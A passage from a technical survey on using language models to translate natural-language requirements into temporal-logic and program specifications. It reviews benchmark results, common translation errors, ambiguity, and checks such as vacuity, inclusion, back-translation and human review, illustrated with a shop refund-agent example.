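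Newcomb and Ochoa used this measure on 15 requirements from real specification documents. They asked six general-purpose models for five drafts of each, without supplying the propositions, and judged all 450 formulas by hand. Pass@1 ranged from 0.63 for GPT-5 mini to 0.83 for GPT 5.2, and pass@5 from 0.87 to 0.93. Twelve of the 15 requirements were solved by every model within five attempts. Newer models have since replaced all six. A company can't rely on pass@5 alone, because somebody still has to recognise the correct draft. Newcomb and Ochoa consider pass@1 more relevant for industry.

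*Equivalence voting* is an attempt to make that choice automatically. Wu, Xiong and colleagues, in *SELP*, a planner for robots, have a model explain and reword a command in 20 ways, and then have a second, fine-tuned model write ten formulas for each version. A program sorts the 200 formulas into groups whose members are logically equivalent, and the planner uses a formula from the largest group. Suppose four drafts of the fraud rule come back:

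- G(*alert* → (¬*refund* W *cleared*))
- G(¬*alert* ∨ (¬*refund* W *cleared*))
- G(*alert* → (¬*refund* U *cleared*))
- G(*alert* → ¬*refund*) W *cleared*

The first two formulas express the same rule in different symbols, so they form a group with two votes and win over the other two, which have one vote each. Comparing the text of the formulas would have produced a four-way tie. Such variation is common in practice. In Newcomb and Ochoa's study, GPT 5.2 had the best pass@1 but was the least likely to write the same formula twice, partly because it expressed the same meaning in several forms.

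Voting raised accuracy from 88.4% to 98.0% on commands for a drone and from 87.4% to 95.2% on commands for a robot arm. The test commands came from the same kind of generator as the training data, though a different model reworded them, so these scores measure accuracy on familiar material. On two older collections written by crowd workers, voting raised accuracy from 92.7% to 96.6% and from 91.0% to 96.0%.

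Wu and colleagues reason that if a model is right more than half the time, a majority vote over its drafts can give high confidence. That holds if the errors are independent, but all the drafts come from the same models reading the same sentence. On one of Newcomb and Ochoa's requirements, 25 of the 30 drafts were wrong and the models repeatedly made the same mistake, so a vote would probably have confirmed it.

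Spot, the equivalence checker used in most of these studies, compares formulas over infinite traces, but logs of agent sessions are finite. Over infinite traces, ¬X *refund* and X ¬*refund* are equivalent. At the last step of a finite trace, the first is true and the second is false. A team that votes on formulas for finite sessions therefore needs a checker that uses the finite-trace definitions.

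### Repairing a draft

When two drafts are not equivalent, some trace satisfies one and violates the other, and a program can find it. For the fraud rule, the trace "*alert*, then the session ends" satisfies the first draft but violates the third, which requires a manager to eventually clear the case. The trace "*cleared*, *alert*, *refund*" satisfies the fourth draft but violates the first, because the fourth lets a clearance at the start of the session lift the ban permanently, even if the alert comes later. Once someone has said whether the shop would accept the trace, the model can use that answer to repair its formula.

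Andresel and colleagues get some of this feedback without a person by checking whether a set of formulas can all be true together. They gave their tool three conflicting requirements: every request must be granted, requests will not be granted, and some request will be made. The solver detected the contradiction and returned the conflicting parts. When they reworded the second requirement as "no request shall be granted", the model mistranslated it as G ¬*request*, meaning that nobody ever makes a request. The formulas still contradicted each other, but the conflicting parts now included the wrong formula, which exposed the error. With two other rewordings, one version of the tool missed the conflict because the model translated each requirement correctly but joined the three formulas with "or". The check also cannot detect a wrong formula that is consistent with the others.

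Asking a model to revise its draft without outside evidence is less dependable. In a test by Danso and colleagues on security requirements, self-revision gave the best of three results when they supplied the propositions and the worst when they didn't.

### Why the reported accuracy varies so much

In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) tested the most recent models in this group of studies. In *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs*, Aruta, Improta and colleagues (2026) worked with a different logic, used to express what an agent or a group of agents can guarantee. The table gives a main result from each study.

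| Study | Sentences | Model | Right meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Drone commands generated from formulas | Fine-tuned CodeLlama 7B, with voting | 98.0% |
| Aruta and colleagues | 218 requirements written by experts | GPT-5.4 | 85.6% |
| Newcomb and Ochoa | 15 requirements from real documents | GPT 5.2, one attempt | 83% |
| Bayat and colleagues | 5,900 sentences generated from random formulas | Claude Opus 4.7 | 69.0% |
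| Danso and colleagues | 56 generated security requirements | Claude 4.5 | 59.4% |
| Andresel and colleagues | nl2spec's 36 hard sentences | Qwen2.5-14B | 50.0% |
| Quansah and Bonnah | Generated requirements from 13 fields | Fine-tuned Flan-T5 3B | 27.8% |

Newer models have superseded all those in the table, so the figures probably understate what a team could achieve in late 2026. The figures also measure different things, so ranking the rows against each other would be misleading.

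Complexity explains part of the spread. Bayat and colleagues generated 897 distinct formulas of varying size so they could separate several kinds of difficulty. Accuracy fell as the formula grew, as its temporal operators nested more deeply, and as the equivalent automaton needed more states and transitions. Sentence length hardly mattered once they accounted for these. Newcomb and Ochoa saw something similar on a small scale with a requirement to retry a failed connection until any of several conditions occurred. They had rated it as hard, but all 30 drafts were correct. The sentence was long, but its parts matched the formula's operators one for one.

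The origin of the test sentences matters too. NeuroNL2LTL's test data come from *VERIFY* (Quansah, Rivas Perea and Bonnah, 2026), for which a program enumerated formulas and a language model, DeepSeek-R1, invented a setting and wrote a sentence for each. The sentences therefore don't express anyone's real requirements, and the formulas nest operators in ways that a shop's policy rarely would. A sentence may also fail to match its formula. A manual review of 10,000 VERIFY entries found errors in fewer than 1%. But when Bayat and colleagues inspected the machine-written sentences that every model had failed on, they rewrote 29.3% of all their paraphrases, and average scores rose by 9 to 11 points. They looked only at failures, so the revision was unlikely to lower scores. Even so, a fair number of the apparent translation errors came from faulty test sentences.

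Translation is harder when the model has to work out the propositions itself, at least if the vocabulary is specialised. A fine-tuned Llama 3 model got 28.2% of VERIFY's formulas right when Quansah and colleagues supplied the setting and the definitions, and 7.7% when they didn't. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 68% on abstract placeholders such as "prop_1" without worked examples, but 48% when the sentences were instructions to a robot and it had to connect phrases with coloured regions of a map.

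Danso and colleagues tested the effect directly with Claude 4.5. Supplying the propositions raised accuracy on security requirements with two of their three prompting methods (from 47% to 53%, and from 40% to 59%) and lowered it with the third (from 44% to 38%). These percentages exclude unusable formulas and are consistent with only 32 to 36 scored formulas per condition, so a few more correct or incorrect formulas would change the comparison. On 56 general requirements, supplying the propositions made little difference.

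The choice of model explains some of the spread in scores, but its effect is hard to isolate. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 15.4% on VERIFY's test set, and its successor scored up to 59.4% on the security requirements, which come from the same collection. Danso and colleagues had also tidied the wording and excluded the unusable formulas, so the newer model doesn't account for the whole difference. Model size matters less than one might expect where training data exist. In Aruta and colleagues' test, a seven-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 765 examples scored 84.4%, with no statistically significant difference from GPT-5.4.

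The scoring rule can change a result as much as the choice of model. GPT-5.4 without examples scored 21% on Aruta and colleagues' strictest measure, which requires the same formula apart from trivial differences in spelling, and 69% when another language model judged the formulas by meaning. The choice of judge also mattered. GPT-5.4's output with examples scored 85.6% when judged by Llama-3.3-70B, which agreed best with human experts, and 63.4% when judged by GPT-5.4 itself. As a judge, GPT-5.4 repeatedly rejected formulas that only renamed a proposition, such as *patient_discharged* for *discharged*.

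### Ambiguous requirements

Some sentences have two reasonable translations, and a benchmark with one reference formula counts one of them as wrong. On nl2spec's hard sentences, Andresel and colleagues got 50.0% when they counted only the original expert's reading and 63.9% when they also accepted other plausible readings. One disputed sentence was "Whenever a and b do not hold, c holds eventually." The expert took the condition to be ¬(*a* ∧ *b*), meaning that *a* and *b* do not both hold, while the model wrote ¬*a* ∧ ¬*b*, meaning that neither holds. The shop rule "if the receipt and the card are not available, escalate" has the same ambiguity. If a customer has lost only the receipt, the rule requires escalation under the expert's reading but not under the model's.

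Aruta and colleagues instead store both readings of an ambiguous requirement and require the model to produce both. For example, "Every rover can guarantee that it will never enter a hazardous area" could mean that each rover can guarantee this alone, or that the rovers can guarantee it by acting together. Requiring both readings is a fairer test, but a monitor can't run on both, so someone has to choose which one it uses.

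Lahiri's request to "remove duplicates" shows what such a choice involves, without any temporal logic. A postcondition can settle, by counting, whether 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 should become 1, 2, 3, 4 or 1, 3, 4. Write in(x) and out(x) for the number of times *x* occurs in the input and in the result. Then, for every number *x*:

- to keep one copy, out(x) = 1 if in(x) ≥ 1, and out(x) = 0 otherwise;
- to drop repeated numbers, out(x) = 1 if in(x) = 1, and out(x) = 0 otherwise.

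The two conditions differ only for numbers that occur at least twice. Here that number is 2, which must appear once under the first condition and not at all under the second. A test on the list 1, 2, 3 would pass under both, so it could not distinguish them.

As with Lahiri's own contract, the order of the output is still unspecified. Suppose the user adds that the program may only delete items, never move them. The second reading then allows only 1, 3, 4. The first still allows two answers, because deleting the later 2 gives 1, 2, 3, 4 and deleting the earlier one gives 1, 3, 2, 4. Most people who ask for duplicates to be removed have probably not considered which copy should survive, and writing the postcondition makes them consider it.

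Equivalence voting would not have revealed this ambiguity. Models typically choose the first reading, so most of 200 drafts would agree on it, and a user who wanted 1, 3, 4 would get the wrong specification. The size of the majority measures how consistently the model reads the sentence. A large second group is still a useful warning, because it may reflect a second reading to ask the user about.

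An organisation can also record in advance how it reads ambiguous phrases, by storing example sentences with their formulas. When Andresel and colleagues' collection of examples contained a near-copy of the disputed "a and b" sentence, the model used the reading stored with it, and changing the stored formula changed the output. A shop could keep its own examples of what "until" and "not available" mean in its policies. Near-copies also inflate benchmark scores. Accuracy on the 36 hard sentences was 75.0% when the collection contained near-copies of 15 of them, and 50.0% when those were removed.

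### Errors that recur

The wrong formulas follow a few patterns, of which syntax errors are the least common. Newcomb and Ochoa recorded only two in 450 drafts. Two of the 15 requirements accounted for about two-fifths of all the wrong formulas.

One of the two allowed only the user who started a call to talk, while the others could only listen. Drafts repeatedly covered the speaker but omitted the listeners, or the reverse. The same error would occur with a shop's rule that "only managers may approve refunds above $100; other staff may only request approval" if the formula restricted the managers and left everyone else free. Such missing parts were the most frequent error in the study, with 32 cases.

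The other requirement allowed a manual override except under two special conditions. GPT-5 mini wrote a formula meaning that if neither condition holds, the override is permitted. When either condition holds, the "if" part is false and the whole formula is true whatever the system does, so the formula doesn't prohibit the override. For "refunds are allowed except during a fraud alert", the useful formula is G(*alert* → ¬*refund*), which a model can easily miss because the sentence appears to be about what is allowed.

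Wrong scope is the most common error in the larger studies. Quansah and Bonnah examined 100 wrong formulas that had passed every automatic check. In 41 of them, an operator covered too much or too little of the formula, as in the fourth draft of the fraud rule. Another 28 had a similar operator in place of the right one, mostly among strong until, weak until and release. *VERIFY*, from the same group, reports identical percentages for a different model, so the two results should count as one finding. Danso and colleagues independently found that wrong temporal scope was the main problem, including on their security requirements.

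Badly chosen propositions cause errors that are harder to notice. Newcomb and Ochoa's models often defined one proposition for "connection successful" and another for "connection unsuccessful" instead of negating the first. A solver treats the two as unrelated, so it allows runs in which a connection both succeeds and fails. The models also tailored propositions to a single sentence, which makes them hard to reuse when another requirement concerns the same event. Newcomb and Ochoa suggest writing the list of propositions in advance, or at least revising it before anyone relies on the formulas. They also want a person to check any complex rule that uses "if … then" and any rule that gives different people different rights.

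## Testing a specification before relying on it

A person who checks a formula by reading it can miss the same errors as the model that wrote it. A machine can run several tests before that review. The easiest to run need only the formula and catch only gross errors. Stronger tests also need recorded runs, rules the team already trusts, examples of right and wrong outputs, a reference formula, or the original sentence.

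### Satisfiability and consistency

A formula is *satisfiable* if at least one trace makes it true, and *valid* if every trace does. An unsatisfiable formula rejects every output and a valid one accepts every output, so neither is useful as a check. One program can test for both, because a formula is valid exactly when its negation is unsatisfiable. For LTLf, the program builds the formula's automaton and looks for a path to an accepting state. Quansah and Bonnah ran both tests on their drafts, and most of the wrong formulas passed.

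Joining all the formulas of a specification with "and" turns the same test into a test of consistency. The solver needs only one trace that makes every formula true, and the easiest to find is often one on which nothing happens. Suppose one rule requires a refund for every request, G(*request* → F *refund*), and another forbids refunds during stocktaking, G ¬*refund*. No agent could follow both once a customer requested a refund, but both are true on a trace with no requests or refunds, so the solver reports that they are consistent. Adding F *request*, which says that a request eventually occurs, exposes the conflict. The contradiction that Andresel and colleagues detected also depended on a statement that some request would be made. Such a statement is worth adding for the condition of every "if … then" rule.

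### Vacuity

A rule may hold on every recorded run only because the situation it governs never arose. Beer, Ben-David, Eisner and Rodeh (2001) and Kupferman and Vardi (2003) developed tests for such vacuous satisfaction in model checking, where a program checks a formula against every possible run of a system. The basic idea is to replace one part of the formula with "true" or "false", whichever makes the whole formula harder to satisfy. If the formula still holds, that part made no difference.

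A session with no fraud alert satisfies the fraud rule from the previous section, G(*alert* → (¬*refund* W *cleared*)). Replacing everything after the arrow with "false" gives G(*alert* → false), which means that no alert ever occurs. The session satisfies this formula too, so the ban on refunds played no part in the original result.

In the session "*alert*, *cleared*, *refund*", the same replacement makes the formula false because there is an alert. Replacing *cleared* with "false" would permanently ban refunds after the alert, but the session contains a refund. Replacing *alert* with "true" would require a new clearance at the refund step, and there is none. Each of these parts affects whether the formula holds, so this session is a real test of the rule.

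A vacuous pass can be correct. For example, ¬*refund* W *verified* holds vacuously when the agent declines a refund. But the shop should worry if a rule about fraud alerts passes vacuously on every session in a month's log, because either there were no alerts that month or the log doesn't record them.

Mathematical statements can be vacuous too. In *Mathesis*, Yu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) studied systems that translate exam problems into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. Two of the translators sometimes wrote statements whose conclusion was simply "True". Another problem asked for a proof that a sequence is arithmetic, but its translation already assumed this. Such statements are easy to prove, but proving them does not solve the original problem.

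Vacuity tests can't detect a formula that imposes a real constraint but the wrong one. For example, the draft of the fraud rule that uses U instead of W would still pass the test on "*alert*, *cleared*, *refund*".

### Inclusion in trusted rules

A team that already trusts some rules can compare a new formula with them. A formula φ is *included* in a rule ψ if every trace that satisfies φ also satisfies ψ, or equivalently if φ ∧ ¬ψ is unsatisfiable. Suppose the shop already trusts ¬*refund* W *verified*, which forbids refunds before verification, and adds G(*loyal_request* → F *refund*), so that loyal customers who request a refund always get one. The trace "*loyal_request*, *refund*" satisfies the new formula but breaks the trusted rule, so the solver returns it as a counterexample.

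Li, Tian and Zhong (2025), in *Automatic Generation of Safety-compliant Linear Temporal Logic via Large Language Model*, built this check into a translation tool called AutoSafeLTL. GPT-4 translates a driving instruction, a program checks whether the formula is included in a traffic rule, and the model revises the formula until it is. On 50 generated instructions, 98% of the first drafts violated the rule. None of the final formulas did, because the tool outputs only formulas that pass. It produced a formula for 36 of the 50 instructions. The other attempts failed because the checking software broke down or because no compliant formula existed.

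Inclusion doesn't show that a formula still expresses the task. Li and colleagues report that 88% of the outputs were consistent in meaning with their instructions, but their own worked example shows what can go wrong. The instruction begins "go straight for 200 meters" and continues with a right turn. After three more rounds of revision, the formula requires that the car

F *straight_200m* ∨ G ¬*straight_200m*,

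which means that it either drives the 200 metres at some point or never does. Every journey satisfies this, so the first leg is no longer required. Nor did any draft require the right turn. The formula says only what must follow the turn if the car makes it, so a car that never turns satisfies that part vacuously.

The trusted rule needs testing as well. As printed, the traffic rule in this example requires a car that never turns right or drives 500 metres straight to be at its destination at every step, including the first. Inclusion is worth checking only after satisfiability, because no trace satisfies a formula that contradicts itself, so such a formula is included in every rule. If the only aim is compliance, a team can join the trusted rule to the new formula with "and". The result is always included in the rule, and a solver can then check whether the rule and the new formula conflict.

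### Soundness and completeness

None of these tests uses what the requirement means. The simplest way to check a specification against that meaning is to collect outputs known to be correct or incorrect and see how the specification classifies them. A specification is *sound* if it accepts every correct output and *complete* if it rejects every incorrect one. A single misclassified example disproves one of these properties, but a finite set of examples can't prove either.

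Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, turned these properties into measures that need only a set of tests, each consisting of an input and a correct output. A specification is sound on the tests if it accepts all of them. To measure completeness, a program alters each correct output in several ways and counts how many of the altered outputs the specification rejects:

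completeness = altered outputs rejected / altered outputs tried.

Lahiri's main example is the request to find the elements that two lists have in common. GPT-4 wrote a specification with two conditions:

- every number in the result is in both lists;
- no number occurs twice in the result.

The first condition works in one direction only. It restricts what may be in the result, but doesn't say what must be. The two-way version replaces it with "a number is in the result *if and only if* it is in both lists". For the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, the right output is 2, 3, and both versions accept it. They differ on the altered outputs:

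| Altered output | One-way version | Two-way version |
|---|---|---|
| empty list | accepts | rejects: 2 and 3 are missing |
| 2 | accepts | rejects: 3 is missing |
| 2, 3, 4 | rejects: 4 is not in both lists | rejects: 4 is not in both lists |
| 2, 2, 3 | rejects: 2 occurs twice | rejects: 2 occurs twice |
| **Completeness** | **2/4 = 0.5** | **4/4 = 1** |

The empty list satisfies the one-way version because it contains no numbers to check, so a program that always returned an empty list would pass verification. The two-way version still needs the condition on repeats, because it would otherwise accept 2, 2, 3 and score 0.75.

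The altered outputs must be wrong. Both versions accept 3, 2, and they should, unless the user cares about order. A program that produced 3, 2 as an alteration and counted it as incorrect would lower the score of a correct specification.

Reviewers had labelled GPT-4's specification "strong", the best of three grades, but it scored 0.6 on its original tests. Lahiri applied the measures to 64 of 153 specifications written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. With a few exceptions, those labelled strong scored above 0.66 and those labelled weak scored below it. One exception was a specification for the largest difference between any two numbers in a list. It required only that the result be at least as large as every difference, so an answer of a million would usually pass. Some other specifications failed the soundness check because the tests contained errors. For example,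 one test gave the cube of 5 as 25.

Most of the 89 specifications left unchecked probably needed only a better parser, but some posed harder problems. To confirm that 97 is prime, for instance, the verifier has to rule out every possible divisor up to 96, which it doesn't do unprompted. The method counts an altered output as rejected when the verifier fails to prove that the output satisfies the specification, but verifiers sometimes fail to prove true statements. Lahiri expects such failures to be rare here, because the verifier has just proved the same specification for the correct output, which differs in a single value.

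The same measures work for traces. For example, the run "*request*, *verified*, *refund*" is correct under a specification that joins ¬*refund* W *verified* with G(*request* → F(*refund* ∨ *declined*)). Deleting the identity check, moving the refund ahead of it or deleting the refund produces a trace that the specification rejects. Duplicating the refund produces one that it accepts, so the score is 0.75 and the test shows that the specification allows a double payment. But no alteration can reveal that the agent paid Ana for Ben's order, because none of the propositions records whose order it was.

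### Examples written to break programs

Lahiri argues in *Intent Formalization* that altered outputs should resemble the mistakes that people and AI systems make, which random edits may not do. Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, found natural mistakes in Codeforces programming contests, where competitors can "hack" a rival's program by submitting an input designed to make it fail. A successful hack provides a valid input and the wrong output that a real program produced for it. If the site refuses the input, the input is an example of an invalid one.

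For each of 581 contest problems, a model had to write a precondition describing the valid inputs and a postcondition describing the correct outputs, in the language of Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. On average, each problem came with 80 valid inputs, 21 invalid ones, 78 correct outputs and 55 wrong ones. A specification passed only if it classified all of them correctly.

| Model | Passed the cases it should accept | Passed all cases |
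|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.4% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 76.6% | 57.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.7% | 51.1% |

Three open-weight models passed all cases on 21.5% to 25.5% of the problems, partly because many of their specifications didn't compile. Newer models have since replaced the leading three. The gap between the columns is still instructive, because a team that tries its formulas only on good runs sees the left-hand figure. (In Agarwal and colleagues' own terms, "sound" and "complete" have the opposite meanings to the ones here.)

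The researchers took 187 problems for which GPT-5.3-Codex had written a wrong specification and each input had only one right output, and asked the model for a Python program instead. It solved 153 of them (82%), so the difficulty of the problems alone doesn't explain the wrong specifications.

### Reference formulas and their errors

If a correct formula already exists, a prover can compare the draft with it for every possible output. *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) does this for 161 programming problems. A model writes a specification in Lean and must then prove it equivalent to a hidden one. The program it writes afterwards must satisfy the hidden specification, so the model gains nothing by writing a weak specification.

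Lahiri objects that equivalence is too strict a measure. A test of equivalence to the two-way specification for common elements would fail both the one-way version and the formula "true", which accepts everything, even though the one-way version catches half of the altered outputs in the table and "true" catches none. In *VERINA*, a similar benchmark, Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025) score soundness and completeness separately, using proofs where they succeed and tests elsewhere. They also point out that CLEVER's method assumes a sound and complete reference. That assumption has not held throughout, as *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of verified code generation in Lean, reports fixes to the CLEVER benchmark.

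*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) gives an idea of how common faulty specifications are. The benchmark contains 12,504 specifications in Dafny, Verus and Lean, for which models must write programs and proofs. The researchers inspected five successful solutions for each language and source, at most 125 in all. Roughly 9% of the specifications they inspected were too weak, some so weak that a trivial program satisfied them, and another 15% were poor translations of the original. Because weak specifications are easier to satisfy, a sample of successes probably contains a higher proportion of them than the whole benchmark. However, the translated specifications in this sample had already been through a compiler and a language model that checked them against their sources.

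An ambiguous sentence needs a reference formula for each of its readings. *FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) uses a hand-built grammar of English to derive the readings and a solver to compare a model's formula with each. The tool accepts a formula if it is equivalent to any of the readings, rejects it only after an exhaustive search, and otherwise abstains. Clark and Katz report near-perfect accuracy on the formulas it accepts or rejects.

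This removes the need for a hidden reference, which a shop wouldn't have, because a shop with a correct formula wouldn't need the draft. But the tool covers only a simple form of first-order logic, which has no operators for time, so it can't check a rule containing "until". It also accepts any reading the grammar allows, including one the shop's managers didn't intend.

### Translating the formula back into English

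The original sentence is the only thing a team always has, so the direct check is to show a language model the sentence and the formula and ask whether they agree. This misses many errors. When Agarwal and colleagues had GPT-5.3-Codex judge its own specifications, it approved 49 of the 191 that their tests had shown to be wrong.

*Back-translation*, or a round trip, turns the formula into English so that it can be compared with the English requirement. Suppose the draft of the fraud rule uses strong until. A faithful description would be "after an alert, a manager always clears the case eventually, and the agent pays no refund before then". The original requirement doesn't include the condition that a manager always clears the case, and this addition is easier to spot in English than in the choice between U and W.

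In October 2026, Amster, Baker and colleagues studied this method in *claimcheck*. They suspected that reading a requirement such as "sort a list" biases a model towards judging that the specification describes sorting. In their tool, one model describes the specification without seeing the requirement. A second model, the judge, compares that description with the requirement without seeing the specification. In one example, the requirement was to remove the front element of an array, but the specification removed the last. The first model wrote that the result contained "all elements except the last one", and the judge reported the mismatch.

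To test the tool, the researchers assembled 3,234 pairs of a requirement and a formal text. Of these, 362 are in Dafny and come from textbook programs. The others are theorem statements from mathematics competitions, with 1,296 in Lean, 920 in Isabelle and 656 in Rocq. In the faulty pairs, either the requirement or the formal text contains a deliberate error, such as a negated theorem, a changed number or a weakened postcondition. All 182 faulty Dafny specifications still pass verification against a program.

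A judge could do well on such a collection just by noticing which texts look edited. The researchers therefore added 1,029 pairs, labelled faithful, with edits that don't change the meaning, such as a double negation or an extra "and true". In Dafny and Lean, a prover confirmed that each edit preserved the meaning. In Isabelle and Rocq, the edits follow rules of logic that hold for any statement.

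The score averages the percentage of faithful pairs the method accepts and the percentage of faulty pairs it rejects. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the judge throughout, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the descriptions. The *informed* single judge also received the tool's list of harmless edits and common kinds of mismatch.

| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
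| Informed single judge | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
| Back-translation, judge also sees the formal text | 84.8 | 87.2 | 83.5 | 91.7 |
| Back-translation | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |

Back-translation scored 8.2 to 9.8 points higher than the single judge and 4.2 to 6.0 points higher than the informed judge. Showing the judge the formal text lowered the score by 1.4 to 4.5 points. Showing the describer the requirement lowered it by 0.8 to 3.0 points, and the tool missed more of the faulty pairs, as one would expect if the describer had started to echo the requirement.

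Most of the gain came from fewer false alarms on faithful pairs. On Lean, the share of faulty pairs that passed rose from 4.1% with the informed single judge to 11.6% with back-translation. A team more concerned about enforcing a wrong rule than about rechecking a good one might prefer the informed single judge for Lean.

The choice of judge mattered more than the method. The researchers repeated the comparison with three other judges, using the version that also shows the judge the formal text. DeepSeek V4 Pro's score rose from 54.7 to 82.2 on Lean. Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest judge, scored 91.4 to 94.8 as a plain single judge, and back-translation changed its informed single-judge score by no more than a point in any language. As an informed single judge, it also beat Claude Sonnet with back-translation in all four languages. Sonnet did better when it didn't see the formal text, so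 Gemini might also gain a little from that stricter version, which the researchers didn't try with it.

Amster and colleagues point out that the collection may be too easy to show clear differences between good methods. Plain negations make up 92% of the faulty pairs in Isabelle and 83% in Rocq, and a negated statement is the easiest fault to catch. Where they changed a number or loosened an inequality, they didn't prove that the meaning had changed, so a few labels may be wrong. Every item is also short enough to take in at once. None of the four collections contains temporal formulas, so the results apply to rules like the refund agent's only by analogy.

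An earlier comparison went the other way. In *Mathesis*, Yu and colleagues tested three methods on formal versions of exam problems that people had labelled by hand, with DeepSeek-V3 in every role:

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct judge | 73% | 100% | 0.85 |
| Round trip | 93% | 50% | 0.65 |
| LeanScorer | 94% | 89% | 0.92 |

The paper is not entirely clear about which verdict counts as positive, but the figures make most sense if it is "faithful". If so, the round trip accepted only half of the faithful translations, but 93% of those it accepted were faithful, compared with 73% for the direct judge. It had a lower F1 score, which weighs the two kinds of error equally, but it would have let fewer bad formulas through. *claimcheck* may have avoided many of the false alarms because its models were told which differences to ignore.

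LeanScorer, the researchers' own method, did best. It splits the problem into its conditions and conclusions, has a model rate how well the formal text matches each one, and rejects the whole translation if any part has a major mismatch. It still sometimes accepted statements that ended in "True", which a vacuity test would have caught.

Clark and Katz warn that if a model makes a systematic mistake when it writes a formula, back-translation may preserve it. Misleading proposition names can cause this. Suppose *verified* becomes true whenever the agent finds an account with the customer's email address, whether or not the customer owns the account. A describer that sees only ¬*refund* W *verified* will write "no refund until the customer's identity has been verified", which matches the requirement. To expose the mismatch, the describer also needs the written designation of each proposition,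 in this case "the agent found an account with this email address".

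## Asking people whether the specification says what they meant

No automatic test can show that the refund desk's managers want what a formula requires. Only the managers know what they want, so somebody has to ask them.

### How well people read formulas

The obvious way to ask is to show people the specification. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, tested this with 62 adults, some from a pool of volunteers and some from research groups in formal methods. The setting was a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to reach a flag and bring it home without running into red players, who never moved. Each participant saw 30 starting positions, each with a specification in signal temporal logic, and chose one of three answers:

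- every plan that satisfies the specification wins;
- no plan can satisfy it;
- some plan satisfies it and still loses.

Participants got 45% right on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications in the pool were valid, so someone who answered "every plan wins" each time would have scored about 50%. Participants leaned toward that answer, usually judging valid specifications correctly but missing the flaw in most of those that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suspect that many people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. A manager who reviewed a refund formula this way would picture a normal refund, see that the formula allows it, and approve the formula.

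Unfamiliar symbols don't explain the result. Participants saw some specifications as raw formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. They preferred the text, but the format didn't significantly affect their accuracy. The length and nesting of the formula didn't either, although all the formulas were fairly short.

Familiarity with formal methods helped a little, but the 13 participants who rated themselves familiar were very confident, and equally so whether they were right or wrong. Because that group was small and the task was new to all of them, Siu and colleagues don't apply their percentages to real systems. They also looked for better evidence that temporal logic is interpretable and found none. Of 25 papers that claimed it was, none had tested the claim on people other than the papers' authors.

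A follow-up study, *STL: Still Tricky Logic (for System Validation, Even When Showing Your Work)* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), tried to help people by using active learning, in which learners work through problems themselves, but the difficulty remained.

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, studied the mistakes people make with temporal logic. The project began at a talk on robot planning, where the speaker's introduction to the logic contained an error that neither the speaker nor most of the audience noticed. The team surveyed 90 students on a logic course, then 57 from the next year's course and 29 researchers who had met the logic before. Finally, they had 11 students think aloud, to separate misconceptions (wrong ideas about the logic) from slips. Participants translated formulas into English and English into formulas, and judged whether a given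 trace satisfied a given formula.

Turning English into formulas produced the most errors. According to Siu and colleagues' summary, people misunderstood "eventually" and "until", and they left out or added "eventually" and "always". Leaving out "always" can disable a rule. Without the G ("always"), the refund formula G(*request* → F(*refund* ∨ *declined*)) becomes *request* → F(*refund* ∨ *declined*), which applies only to a request made at the very first step. If the customer says hello first, the agent can ignore the refund request that follows and still pass.

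*Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic (LTL)* (Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) extended this research to finite traces, the kind an agent's session produces.

Some errors arise because English sentences imply things they don't state. "Pay the refund after the manager approves" suggests that the agent must not pay earlier, but doesn't say so. In *Linguistic Theories Coincide with Misformalization in Temporal Logic*, Gordon (2025) examined data from one study of formalization errors and found that such implied meanings could contribute to nearly half of the novices' mistakes and most of the experts'.

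Greenman and colleagues' participants translated formulas into English fairly well, which seems to conflict with the capture-the-flag result. However, one group had training in the logic and the other mostly did not. The tasks also differed. A person can correctly paraphrase ¬*refund* W *verified* as "no refund until verification" without foreseeing that one verification allows ten refunds.

### Asking about runs instead of formulas

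Siu and colleagues recommend letting people choose among several specifications, and showing them example runs. *Distinguishing traces* combine the two ideas. The user sees only runs and says whether each is acceptable, while a program works out which formulas the answers rule out. Roy and Huang use this procedure:

1. The user accepts or rejects a few initial runs. The program lists every formula, up to a size limit, that agrees with those answers.
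2. The program takes the smallest formula as its current guess and picks another from the list as a rival.
3. It searches for a run that one of the two accepts and the other rejects. If there is none, they mean the same thing, and the program drops the rival without asking anything.
4. Otherwise it shows the run to the user. Either answer contradicts one of the two formulas. The program deletes every formula that the answer contradicts, and if the guess is among them, the rival becomes the new guess.
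5. The program repeats steps 2 to 4 until no formula on the list differs in meaning from the guess.

Take the delivery robot again, which must deliver after each pickup before it picks up anything else. The user first accepts the run "pickup, deliver" and rejects a run in which both happen at the same step. That rejection already rules out G(*pickup* → F *deliver*), because F also counts the present step. Later, the guess is G(*pickup* → F X *deliver*), which requires some later delivery after each pickup. The rival is the formula the user needs,

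G(*pickup* → X(¬*pickup* U *deliver*)).

The two formulas differ on "pickup, pickup, deliver". The user rejects this run, so the program replaces its guess with the rival. It then has to rule out the remaining formulas, and it finishes after 20 answers in total.

The program needs only 16 if it is also allowed to ask a question in ordinary language. When the program asks whether anything required is missing, the user replies that the object should be delivered after a pickup. The program treats this reply as a partial requirement and first searches the formulas that meet it.

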